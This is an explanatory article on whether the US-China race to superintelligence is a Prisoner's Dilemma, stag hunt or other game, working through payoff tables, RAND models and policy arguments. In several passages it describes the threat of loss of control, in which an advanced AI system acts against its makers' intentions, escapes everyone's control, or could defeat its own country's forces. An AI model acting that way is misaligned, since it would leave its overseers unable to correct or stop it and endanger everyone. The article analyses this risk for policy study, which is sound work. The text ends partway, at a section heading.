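# Is the race to superintelligence a Prisoner's Dilemma? Game-theoretic models of AI competition between great powers

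## The games and the race they describe

The race to superintelligence is the competition, chiefly between the United States and China, to be the first to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI that far exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches humans at most of those tasks. Commentators often call the race a Prisoner's Dilemma, after a problem in game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each party does better by pressing ahead, whatever the other does, but if both press ahead, both end up worse off than if both had held back.

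Other games also fit the race under different assumptions, and the choice between them matters for policy. If racing is each side's best choice whatever its rival does, a promise to stop won't hold by itself, because each government would gain by breaking it. An agreement can work only if it changes what the two sides stand to gain or lose, for instance by attaching heavy penalties to cheating. If each side would instead rather stop as long as the other stops, an agreement only has to give each government good enough evidence that the other is keeping its word.

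### The race at the end of 2026

American companies build the strongest models, and Chinese companies are some months behind. The leading American developers are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. Their main Chinese rivals are Moonshot AI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba. American-led restrictions keep many of the most advanced chips, and the machines for making them, out of China.

The size of the American lead depends on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capability index, found that every frontier model since 2023 was American and that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, in data through about the end of 2025. It estimated that in early 2026 the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and which Chinese companies lead in making, were four months behind the best closed models.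 Stanford University's AI Index compared test scores instead and found the top American model only 2.7% ahead of the top Chinese one, according to Caixin Global (2026). Rankings also change quickly. ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world shortly after its release in July 2026 but fell to ninth by mid-September because American companies had released newer models.

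Nobody has built ASI, so any account of what the winner would gain is conjecture. On a modest view, the first country to get there gains influence over technical standards, access to new markets, and some military and diplomatic leverage. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) lists gains of this kind for AGI. On a more dramatic view, the winner could dominate the world. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes how that might happen. AI systems that do AI research could speed up their own improvement, and a small lead could then grow into a decisive one. Some analysts fear that a country with such a lead could cancel its rival's nuclear deterrent by finding the rival's missile submarines or building a leak-proof missile defence. But the political scientist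 James Fearon thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts even if ASI aided them, and other analysts expect espionage to make any lead short-lived.

The prize comes with a danger that earlier arms races lacked, the loss of control. This means that an advanced AI system acts against its makers' intentions and nobody can stop it. Loss of control would harm the winner of the race as well as the loser, and most of the disagreement about which game the two countries are playing is about how much weight this danger deserves.

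It is also uncertain whether two countries are racing to ASI. Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to reach ASI before the United States, though they think American talk of a race could push China into one. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), when Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for AI incidents, the White House added that the two leaders would use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Official statements since then do not help settle the question, because the phrase may mean AI of any kind.

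### Reading a two-by-two table

Game theorists write a choice of this sort as a table. Here, the United States chooses the row and China the column. Each country can race, which means developing ASI at full speed, or hold back, which may mean a ban, a pause or a slower and safer pace, depending on the model. Each cell lists the United States' payoff first and China's second, from 4 for a country's best outcome to 1 for its worst. The payoffs only rank the outcomes, so a 4 may be slightly better than a 3 or vastly better.

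The Prisoner's Dilemma looks like this.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

In the top right cell, the United States holds back while China races. The entry "1, 4" means this is the worst outcome for the United States and the best for China.

Each column of the table fixes China's choice, so comparing the American payoffs within a column shows the best choice for the United States. If China holds back, the United States gets 3 by holding back and 4 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 1 by holding back and 2 by racing. Racing is better in both columns, so it is a *dominant strategy*, a choice that is best whatever the other player does. The table is symmetric, so racing is dominant for China as well.

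A *Nash equilibrium* is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing its own choice alone. If both countries hold back, either can raise its payoff from 3 to 4 by racing, so that pair is not an equilibrium. If only one races, the other can go from 1 to 2 by racing too, so those pairs are not equilibria either. If both race, a country that stopped alone would drop from 2 to 1, so neither stops. Both racing is therefore the only equilibrium, even though each country would get 3 instead of 2 if both held back.

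Four letters make it possible to compare one game with another. They stand for a single player's payoffs:

- R, the reward, when both hold back
- T, the temptation, when it alone races
- P, the punishment, when both race
- S, the sucker's payoff, when it alone holds back

A Prisoner's Dilemma is any game in which T > R > P > S for both players.

### Where the Prisoner's Dilemma comes from

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) describes two prisoners, Tanya and Cinque, whom the police have arrested for robbing a bank and put in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each the same offer. If only one confesses, that one goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor can convict them only on minor firearms charges. Each is better off confessing whatever the other does, so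 two prisoners who care only about their own freedom will both confess and do worse than if both had stayed silent. In the AI race, holding back corresponds to silence and racing corresponds to confession.

The game existed before the story about prisoners. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher worked at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation that then studied military strategy, and wanted to know whether real people would reach a Nash equilibrium. In early 1950 they persuaded two colleagues to play a game with these payoffs a hundred times in a row. The theory predicted that the players would settle into mutual defection, but they did not. Nash replied that a hundred linked rounds are a different game from a single one, so the result did not show that cooperation is rational when people play only once.

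The mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the prison sentences to explain the game to psychologists at Stanford. Many accounts, including that of Abraham and colleagues, also credit him with the name. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy used to as well, but now gives a 1957 work by Luce and Raiffa as the name's earliest known use in print.

### Stag hunt, Chicken, Deadlock and Harmony

The stag hunt takes its name from a story about two hunters. They can catch a stag together, or either can catch a rabbit alone, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. The game's conditions are R > T, P > S and R > P. Some writers call it a trust dilemma or an assurance game.

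| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Neither choice is dominant, because each country wants to do what the other does. There are two equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race, and both countries prefer the first. A government might have these preferences if it thinks ASI is too dangerous to build when nobody else is building it, but would rather compete than let a rival build it alone. Whether racing is rational therefore depends on what a country expects its rival to do.

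In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses face. If neither swerves, both die. The payoff ordering is T > R > S > P.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 3, 3 | 2, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 2 | 1, 1 |

Each country wants to do the opposite of what the other does. The equilibria are the two lopsided cells, in which one country races and the other gives way. Racing pays only against a rival that will yield, so each side has a reason to look as though it will never yield itself, and if both do this too well they reach the outcome that both fear most. (The stag hunt and Chicken each have one more equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with particular odds. Ranks are not enough to calculate those odds; for that one needs to know how much better one outcome is than another.)

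Deadlock differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma in one respect: R and P change places, so that T > P > R > S.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 2, 2 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 3, 3 |

As before, racing is the dominant strategy and mutual racing is the only equilibrium, but both countries now prefer mutual racing to mutual restraint. A government would have this preference if it thought ASI was fairly safe and so valuable that an even chance of winning it was better than a world without it. There is no dilemma in this game, because a treaty that stopped both countries would leave each worse off by its own judgment.

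In Harmony, holding back is dominant for both players, which requires R > T and S > P.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **United States holds back** | 4, 4 | 2, 3 |
| **United States races** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |

In Harmony, each country does better by staying out of the race whatever its rival does, so mutual restraint is the only equilibrium and neither country needs a promise from the other. Staying out while a rival races could make sense if a second racer added so much to the danger that joining in only made things worse.

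### The comparisons that sort the games

These games differ mainly in how two pairs of payoffs compare. The comparison between T and R determines whether a country would rather get ahead or leave ASI unbuilt when its rival holds back. The comparison between P and S determines whether it would rather join a dangerous contest or let its rival have ASI uncontested when the rival races.

| | P > S: race if the rival races | S > P: hold back if the rival races |
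|---|---|---|
| **T > R: race if the rival holds back** | Prisoner's Dilemma or Deadlock | Chicken |
| **R > T: hold back if the rival holds back** | Stag hunt | Harmony |

The top left cell contains two games, which are distinguished by a third comparison, between P and R. If R is larger, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and both countries would be better off if neither raced. If P is larger, the game is Deadlock. Racing is dominant in both games, so the comparison doesn't affect what either country does when it chooses alone, but it does determine whether they have anything to negotiate about.

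So an argument about fear alone cannot show that the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma. Someone who says "if we stop, China will build it anyway" has given a reason to think that P > S, but P > S is also true of the stag hunt. To show that the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma, one must also show that T > R, meaning that a country would want to build ASI even if it knew that its rival had stopped.

One can easily label a race without making this second comparison. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, pairs capability races with the Prisoner's Dilemma, brinkmanship with Chicken, and the adoption of safe practices with the stag hunt. In one scenario, a defence minister negotiates over autonomous weapons, and the minister's best outcome is to accelerate while the rival keeps to the limits. That ranking makes the scenario a Prisoner's Dilemma. If the minister thought the weapons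 too dangerous to build even without competition, the same negotiation would be a stag hunt. The label depends on the preferences, and the dispute is over what real governments prefer.

### What a two-by-two table leaves out

Each payoff in these tables is an average over possible outcomes. If both countries race, the United States might win, lose, or build a system that escapes everyone's control. P is the average value of these outcomes, weighted by how likely each one is. Two people can therefore agree on how good or bad every outcome is and still disagree about which game the countries are playing, because they assign different odds to catastrophe.

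The tables also treat each country as a single player with a single set of preferences. In their RAND model, for example, Abraham and colleagues assume that governments guide their companies' choices, though they acknowledge that the actual race involves private firms and other states. A company may care much more than its government does about whether it finishes first or second. With more players, an agreement also has to restrain more parties.

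Another assumption is that each side knows the other's payoffs. This matters less in a Prisoner's Dilemma, where, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, a player needs to know only its own payoffs, because racing is best for it regardless of what the other player wants. In a stag hunt, a government that would gladly hold back must still judge whether its rival would too. If it wrongly concludes that the rival is determined to win, it will race, and the rival will then have good reason to race as well.

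The two countries don't need to have the same preferences. If China has the preferences of the stag hunt and the United States has those of the Prisoner's Dilemma, the United States races because racing is its dominant strategy. China knows this and races too, because it prefers a mutual race to being left behind. Both end up worse off than under mutual restraint, even though China would have stopped if the United States had. One government with a dominant strategy of racing is therefore enough to produce the Prisoner's Dilemma's outcome, provided that the other government knows about it and has P > S.

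Finally, the players in these games move once and at the same time. Real AI development takes years, and each country can see at least part of what the other is doing. In the stag hunt table, if the United States could hold back first and let China see it, China would get 4 by holding back too and 3 by racing, so the problem of trust would disappear. In Chicken, a country gains by visibly committing itself to racing first, because its rival then gets 2 by holding back and 1 by racing, and so holds back. In a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, moving first helps neither side, because the second player does best to race whatever the first has done. Holding back can be worthwhile there only if the players expect to meet again and can punish racing in later rounds.

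## The case that the race is a Prisoner's Dilemma

Most people who think the United States has to race believe that China will keep building AI whatever the United States does, and that a world where only China had superintelligence would be intolerable. Many also think it is dangerous, and some would like everyone to slow down. But they doubt that either country would keep a promise to slow down, because the country that broke it could win everything.

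### The argument for racing

The argument took its current form in *Situational Awareness* (2024), a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. One chapter, *The Free World Must Prevail*, argues that ASI would give its owner a decisive military advantage. Aschenbrenner compares this to the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's destroyed the world's fourth-largest army in a hundred-hour ground war, losing 292 soldiers to Iraq's 20,000 to 50,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in ASI could matter as much, because ASI would compress decades of weapons research into a few years. If AI improved itself quickly enough, a lead of a few months might be enough.

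Coming second would then mean much more than losing some markets. Past dictators could lose power to a coup or a revolt, but a dictator with ASI could have robot soldiers and police that always obeyed, and might rule permanently. Aschenbrenner admits he doesn't know what the Chinese Communist Party intends, but he thinks its record makes the risk too great to take.

He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful". He thinks governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also understand that a delay of a few months could leave them behind permanently. Any of them could start a secret crash programme and overpower the rest. He contrasts this with the nuclear agreements of the 1980s, which left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each. A side that cheated by building more gained little, because the other could still destroy it. An agreement to have no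 nuclear weapons at all would be far less stable, and he thinks the same is true of AI disarmament if a few months' lead is decisive.

The chapter contains the comparisons that define a Prisoner's Dilemma, though it doesn't mention the game. A country does better in a close race than by leaving ASI to its rival (P > S). A country that races while its rival holds back gains a decisive advantage (T > R). And a close race is so dangerous that even the winner might have only a "pyrrhic victory", which suggests that both countries would be better off under restraint if restraint could last (R > P). The claim about secret crash programmes matters most here because it gives a reason to believe T > R, which many versions of the argument don't provide.

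Hunter Ash, a more recent advocate, makes a different argument. The essay *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* (2026) quotes him at length but rejects his conclusion. Ash points out that a country can own nuclear weapons without firing them, and so keep them in reserve for retaliation. For people who fear AGI, building it and firing it are the same act. A country that has kept its promise not to build therefore has nothing to retaliate with if its rival builds in secret and succeeds. Ash concludes that a ban can't rest on deterrence unless the chance of catastrophe is well above 50%, a figure the essay disputes.

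Calls for a ban have drawn similar replies from American think tanks. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, released its Statement on Superintelligence. According to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), the signatories wanted to prohibit the development of ASI until there was broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. The American Enterprise Institute responded within a week with *AI Ban Backers Risk Freezing Progress* (2025). The institute's earlier *Stop the AI Pause* had argued that even a temporary limit would hurt democracies facing authoritarian competitors such as China. It cited as a precedent the Soviet Union, which kept developing biological weapons despite a treaty against them.

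Opposition to a ban doesn't always rest on a Prisoner's Dilemma, though. In *Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warns that a ban would weaken national security. But he also regards today's AI systems as "powerful tools, not autonomous threats" and the case for prohibition as speculation. If he is right about the danger, a mutual race would do the two countries little or no harm, and mutual restraint would deprive both of the benefits. Those preferences are closer to Deadlock.

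Politicians and journalists tend to state only part of the argument. In July 2026 Donald Trump told reporters that whoever wins the AI race "is probably going to win, period", as Greminger (2026) notes in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*. This is a claim about the size of the prize, not a reason to think that both countries would be better off stopping. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a petition in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked Washington to back an international framework for slowing AI development. The signatories thought that competitive pressure prevented any company from slowing down alone. Axios calls this "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, while any company or country that slows alone risks defeat. But this could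 also be a stag hunt, since Axios doesn't show that a company would still want to go fast if it knew the others had slowed down.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued for building AI while increasingly wanting to slow it down. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he wrote that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would keep going, and that he saw no way to persuade them to stop without a means of enforcement. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly and democratic governments to try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he still called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

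These positions are consistent if we distinguish halting AI development from slowing it down. "Undesirable" suggests that Amodei would reject a complete halt even if China were certain to comply, because he thinks that AI's benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He would welcome a slower pace if others kept to it. The same person can therefore have Deadlock preferences about a halt and Prisoner's Dilemma or stag hunt preferences about a slowdown.

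A commentary by LawAI, a research institute for law and AI, argues that two evenly matched countries have a reason to call off the race: each has a serious chance of losing, so each may prefer the status quo to an expensive gamble. This supports R > P, but it leaves open whether either country would keep to an agreement after the other had stopped racing.

### The RAND model

Abraham and colleagues reduce that question to a little algebra. Two countries choose once, at the same time, between a baseline pace and an accelerated pace that gives less priority to reducing risk. Holding back in this model means building AGI more slowly and safely, and one of the two countries builds it in any case. The model has four quantities:

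- A is the payoff to the country that builds AGI first.
- B is the payoff to the other country, which still gets to use the technology.
- x is the chance that a country at the baseline pace finishes first when its rival accelerates. It is less than one half.
- c is a cost that both countries bear if either of them accelerates. It covers misuse, conflict between great powers and loss of control.

Like the payoffs, c is an average, so a 1% chance of a disaster that each country values at −100 makes c equal to 1.

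When both countries choose the same pace, each has an even chance of finishing first. If neither accelerates, each country's expected payoff is R = 0.5A + 0.5B. If both accelerate, the odds are the same but each loses c, so P = 0.5A + 0.5B − c. A country that accelerates alone finishes first with probability 1 − x and gets T = (1 − x)A + xB − c. Its rival gets S = xA + (1 − x)B − c.

R is always greater than P, because c is positive. P is always greater than S as well. Both contain the same cost, which cancels, and accelerating raises a country's chance of finishing first from x to one half. So a country in this model should always accelerate if its rival does, however large the danger is. Only the comparison between T and R is in doubt. T is greater than R if

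(1 − x)A + xB − c > 0.5A + 0.5B

which simplifies to

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival holds back. It is the increase in the country's chance of finishing first, multiplied by how much better first place is than second. If this gain is greater than the cost, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and if the cost is greater, it is a stag hunt, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

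The result changes easily. With made-up values of 10 for A, 2 for B and 0.3 for x, the gain is 0.2 × 8, or 1.6.

| One country's payoff | c = 1 | c = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| T: it alone accelerates | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| R: neither accelerates | 6 | 6 |
| P: both accelerate | 5 | 3 |
| S: it alone holds back | 3.4 | 1.4 |

With a cost of 1, a country whose rival holds back gets 6.6 by accelerating and 6 by holding back too. Both countries therefore accelerate, and each gets 5. With a cost of 3, accelerating alone brings only 4.6, less than the 6 each gets when both hold back, so neither country wants to accelerate first. Either would still follow if the other accelerated, because following brings 3 and holding back brings 1.4.

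The title *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* names only one of these two results. RAND's newsletter used a more accurate heading for the work, "Competition or Cooperation?", in *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025). Abraham and colleagues don't estimate A, B, x or c, so they show under what conditions the race would be a Prisoner's Dilemma, but not whether it is one.

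The condition also limits how much expected harm a Prisoner's Dilemma can involve. Since x can't fall below zero, the left side can't exceed half of A − B. Even if accelerating guaranteed victory, the game would be a Prisoner's Dilemma only if the expected harm were less than half of what a country loses by finishing second. With the numbers above, that limit is 4. Someone who believes the expected harm is greater can still argue for racing against a rival that races, but the model produces a Prisoner's Dilemma only if they also assume a larger A − B.

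### How much depends on the assumptions

Advocates of racing would reject the assumption that B is positive, which makes the prize larger. A positive B means that a country still gains from its rival's AGI, whereas Aschenbrenner fears permanent subjection. Suppose B is −10 instead of 2. The difference between the payoffs for finishing first and second rises from 8 to 20, and the gain from accelerating alone rises from 1.6 to 4. A cost of 3 now produces a Prisoner's Dilemma, with T, R, P and S at 1, 0, −3 and −7. A government that fears losing more will therefore accept more danger to win.

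That effect also depends on the assumption that exactly one country is certain to build AGI. Under that assumption, each country has an even chance of coming second even when both hold back, so a country that dreads second place has a reason to accelerate against a cautious rival. If both countries kept to a ban, nobody would come second. If the status quo is worth 0 and a country that breaks the ban is sure to win, the payoff from breaking it is A − c, so B doesn't affect the decision. Fear of a Chinese superintelligence is then a reason to race if China races, but not to break a ban that China is keeping.

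This doesn't make a ban easy to sustain. With A at 10 and c at 3, the country that breaks it gets 7 instead of 0, so the temptation to cheat is much greater than under a slowdown in any of the examples above. Aschenbrenner's worry about secret crash programmes is about this difference. The worry has less force if the danger is comparable to the prize, and the danger and the prize may be hard to separate.

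Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, attacks the racing argument from this side. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but asks how a small lead in AI models would turn into military domination when factories, energy, alliances and logistics also matter. If they do matter, A − B is smaller than advocates of racing suppose. If AI becomes so powerful that they don't, he asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control it. In the RAND model, A − B can rise without changing c. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that a link between rewards and costs could change what the countries do. For ASI such a link seems likely, because the abilities that would let a system defeat a rival's army would also make it hard to stop.

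The model also imposes the whole cost on both countries as soon as one of them accelerates, so joining a race never adds to the danger. Aschenbrenner disagrees, since he thinks a close race is the most dangerous kind. He argues that a country with a two-year lead could spend six months of it on safety work, while a country with a two-month lead could not. If the cost is 1 when one country accelerates and 3 when both do, and B returns to 2, then T, R, P and S become 6.6, 6, 3 and 3.4. Each country would now rather hold back than join a rival that accelerates, which makes the game Chicken. With B at −10, the same costs give a Prisoner's Dilemma again, with payoffs of 3, 0, −3 and −5. So if two racers are more dangerous than one, the case for a Prisoner's Dilemma depends on losing being very bad.

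The cost also need not fall equally on both countries. A government might expect its rival to suffer more from AI-designed weapons, or think itself better able to contain an accident. It would then subtract less than the full c from its own payoff and have a stronger reason to accelerate. Misuse and war could harm one country more than the other, but an AI system that nobody could stop probably would not.

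The model also simplifies by assuming that both countries see the same risks. If the United States puts the cost at 3 and China puts it at 1, the United States has the preferences of a stag hunt and China those of a Prisoner's Dilemma. China then races whatever the United States does, so the United States races too, and by its own estimate gets 3 instead of the 6 it would get under mutual restraint. In *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (2026), written after a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic had spread fear of AI among Americans, the economics writer Noah Smith argues that China must become "properly scared" as well.

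The assumption of even odds is doubtful too, since American companies are ahead. Suppose the United States would finish first 70% of the time if both countries went at the same pace. Accelerating alone might raise that to 80%, a gain of 0.1 × 8, or 0.8. That is less than the cost of 1, so the United States would rather hold back as long as China did. China starts from 30%, and if accelerating alone doubled its chance to 60%, it would gain 2.4. In this example racing is a dominant strategy for the follower but not for the leader, which fits the American worry that China would cheat. With other odds the roles would reverse. If accelerating guaranteed the leader victory but barely improved the follower's chances, the United States would have the incentive to cheat.

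### From racing to sabotage

A second RAND model, from *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), starts with a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma between the United States and China in which the hostile choice is sabotage. The two economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate. But each country does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does, so the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

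The harm in this game comes from what the countries do to each other. In the model of Abraham and colleagues, R is greater than P only because accelerated AI is dangerous, and with no danger there would be no dilemma. Root's first game is a Prisoner's Dilemma before he has added any existential risk, so even a government that considered AI perfectly safe could have a reason to want an agreement. (Other analysts treat the threat of sabotage as a deterrent that could keep both countries from racing, which brings the game closer to Chicken.)

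Root then adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough in AGI might make possible, repeated rounds, and the option of a pre-emptive strike. Each addition increases the incentive to compete and makes the relationship less stable. This result is unusual for repeated rounds, which normally help cooperation, and Abraham and colleagues find that they can do so in a multi-round version of their model. But the threat of later punishment does not deter a player who expects a single breakthrough to leave its rival unable to retaliate.

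Cooperation becomes possible only when Root includes existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse, misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their makers did not intend) and the spread of dangerous capabilities. Including them has an effect like raising c from 1 to 3. A country may still gain from sabotage in any one round, but a growing danger can eventually outweigh those gains. Root says only that such risks could create the conditions for cooperation on nonproliferation. If governments respond only after the danger has built up, they may develop weapons and grow distrustful in the early rounds, which would make a later agreement harder.

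### What would make restraint hold

Verification helps only if a country caught cheating is penalized. In the example with a cost of 1, even a country that knew its rival was holding back would get 6.6 by accelerating and only 6 by holding back. A penalty greater than 0.6 would remove the temptation if inspectors were sure to catch a cheat. If they had an even chance, the penalty would have to exceed 1.2.

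Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict dangerous research. Verification is central to it because the parties don't trust each other. Beall (2025), who takes a more hawkish view, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that the United States would out-compete China commercially and militarily, but that the superintelligence race "cannot be won – only survived". Still, he thought a deal with China might be possible if the two countries could put suitable verification in place.

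The American Enterprise Institute cites the Soviet biological weapons programme, which the Soviet Union could expand with little fear of exposure because the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspection system. This is good evidence against relying on promises, but weaker evidence against an agreement with inspections and penalties. It remains unclear, however, who could impose a heavy penalty on either of the world's two strongest countries.

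A government can also change the payoffs without punishing anyone, by making second place less bad. If the winner agreed to share enough of the benefits to raise B from 2 to 6, a country would get 8 under mutual restraint and 7.8 by accelerating alone. This would turn the Prisoner's Dilemma into a stag hunt without making the technology any safer. But the winner would have to keep this promise after gaining the power to break it.

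Aschenbrenner argues that the United States should share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence with China, but only after making its own victory certain. It would also offer a guarantee of non-interference, and in return China would accept safety rules and nonproliferation. China would have little reason to refuse, because it could no longer win the race. The plan therefore relies on a large American lead to change China's payoffs, and it requires the United States to race until it has one. Aschenbrenner recognises that a rival facing certain defeat might attack first, and he intends the offer partly to prevent this.

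Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, suggests how a single AI company could lose less by pausing first. The company would stop its work on making models more capable, move staff to safety and products, and resume training if others didn't pause too. Because it could resume, it would lose only some of its lead, whereas a player who holds back alone in a one-shot game gets S and can't reverse the choice. That makes it less risky for the company to find out whether its rivals would also rather stop.

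## The case that the race is a stag hunt

A country that would gladly stop if its rival stopped can still end up racing. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). No higher authority enforces promises between states, so each has to protect itself, and many of the steps it takes to do so make other states less safe, a problem known as the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a navy to protect its shipping, but a navy strong enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade, whatever Britain intended.

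Jervis used the stag hunt to show that states can fall into an arms race even if they would all prefer to disarm. A state may arm because it fears that another state has misunderstood the situation, can't control itself, or distrusts a third party. If it voices the fear, the others have more reason to arm, and the fear becomes more reasonable. Leaders also can't bind their successors, so a rival that sincerely wants restraint today may want something else in ten years.

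Jervis cites a British army memorandum of 1903 about a railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If only Britain built one, Britain would gain a defensive advantage (T). If only Russia did, Russia would gain an offensive one (S). If both did, the advantages would cancel out and Britain would have spent a good deal of money for nothing (P). The memorandum favoured building, but it never mentioned the case in which neither country built (R), and Jervis thought this strongly biased the analysis. People who say that China will build ASI if America doesn't also leave out the case in which neither builds it.

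The pressure to arm depends most on S, the payoff from holding back alone. A hunter who will starve unless he eats today will chase the rabbit, even if he prefers venison and trusts his companions. A state that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see. When Americans debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb, they disagreed about whether the country could survive a Russian lead. Opponents thought it had enough of a margin to do so, while supporters thought a Russian lead would make catastrophe almost certain. Aschenbrenner fears permanent subjection, which would put the United States in the position of the starving hunter. If he is right, restraint will be hard to sustain even if both countries prefer it.

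### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the usual reasons for racing are also reasons not to race. They grant two assumptions made by advocates of racing. The first is that ASI would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, which would require ASI to increase military power too abruptly for others to catch up and to defeat nuclear deterrence. The second is that states understand this and care above all about their own survival. They conclude that, under these assumptions, a country trying to build ASI would risk provoking a war, losing control of the system, and destroying its own political order.

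If China believed that an American project would soon neutralise its nuclear deterrent, it might attack data centres and chip factories before the project was finished, perhaps using cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to avoid this risk. China might not grasp what ASI means, but then it would not be racing and the United States would have no reason to. The project might stay secret, but its enormous data centres and electricity use would be hard to hide. Or China might expect to win and so prefer racing to attacking, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Better protection against spies wouldn't solve the problem, because China would have more reason to attack if it couldn't keep pace by stealing the research.

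Rendall and colleagues doubt that war would follow so readily. Officials with no experience of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and a nuclear power seems unlikely to go to war with another over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think an attack would be more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

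These doubts don't all help the case for racing. Officials who dismissed ASI as science fiction would not race to build it. The fear of nuclear retaliation is a better objection, because a Chinese government that understood ASI perfectly might still consider an attack too dangerous. A little evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, a game in which people play government leaders and company executives as advanced AI develops. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), governments in the game that think they are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop whoever is ahead. Players don't have to live with the results, so the game shows that the idea occurs to people, but not how often a real government would act on it.

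Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is in general, but they argue that the risk must be greater if ASI gives a decisive advantage. Almost by definition, a system that could defeat the armed forces of a superpower could also defeat those of the country that made it. They also think such a system would be harder to control, because it could get so far ahead of every rival only if AI were improving extremely fast. Its makers would then have little time to develop new safeguards or find out whether the old ones still worked. This is plausible, but it leaves open whether the risk is 2% or 50%. Aschenbrenner would answer that a country with a long lead could use some of it to work on safety. Katzke and Futerman think the countries that were behind would see a long lead and could intervene before it became decisive.

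Even if the country kept control of its ASI, the small group of people running it would have a decisive advantage over the army, the courts and the legislature as well as over foreign powers. Katzke and Futerman conclude that the United States could win the race but lose the liberal democracy it was trying to protect. That would seriously harm citizens, but some of the officials who decide whether to race might expect to hold this power themselves and see it as a benefit of winning. The Chinese Communist Party has no liberal democracy to protect, though its leaders could still fear that a rival faction would seize the system. The danger to political freedom is therefore better evidence of what the two populations should want than of what their governments want.

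*Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) gives a shorter version of the argument, describing the dangers as barriers that a country has to get past one after another. The odds multiply, so a country with an 80% chance of getting past each of the three would get past all of them only about half the time.

For the race to be a stag hunt rather than a Prisoner's Dilemma, Katzke and Futerman also need R > T, meaning that each country does better under mutual restraint than by building alone. Their argument supports this, because a country that builds alone could still face war, loss of control or a domestic seizure of power. But some of the danger comes from haste, and a country without a competitor has less reason to hurry, so the argument is stronger against a mutual race than against building alone.

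Katzke and Futerman's payoff table doesn't match their text if the first payoff in each cell is the row player's, as is usual.

| One country's payoff | As printed, row player first | As their text requires |
|---|---|---|
| R: both hold back | 10 | 10 |
| T: it alone races | 0 | 2 |
| P: both race | 1 | 1 |
| S: it alone holds back | 2 | 0 |

With the printed numbers, a country gets 10 instead of 0 by holding back against a restrained rival, and 2 instead of 1 by holding back against a racing one. Restraint is then dominant, which makes the game Harmony. But Katzke and Futerman write that if one country races, the other does better to race too. Exchanging the 2 and the 0 fixes the problem and gives a stag hunt. (The table is also correct as it stands if the column player's payoff comes first in each cell.)

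### How likely catastrophe has to be

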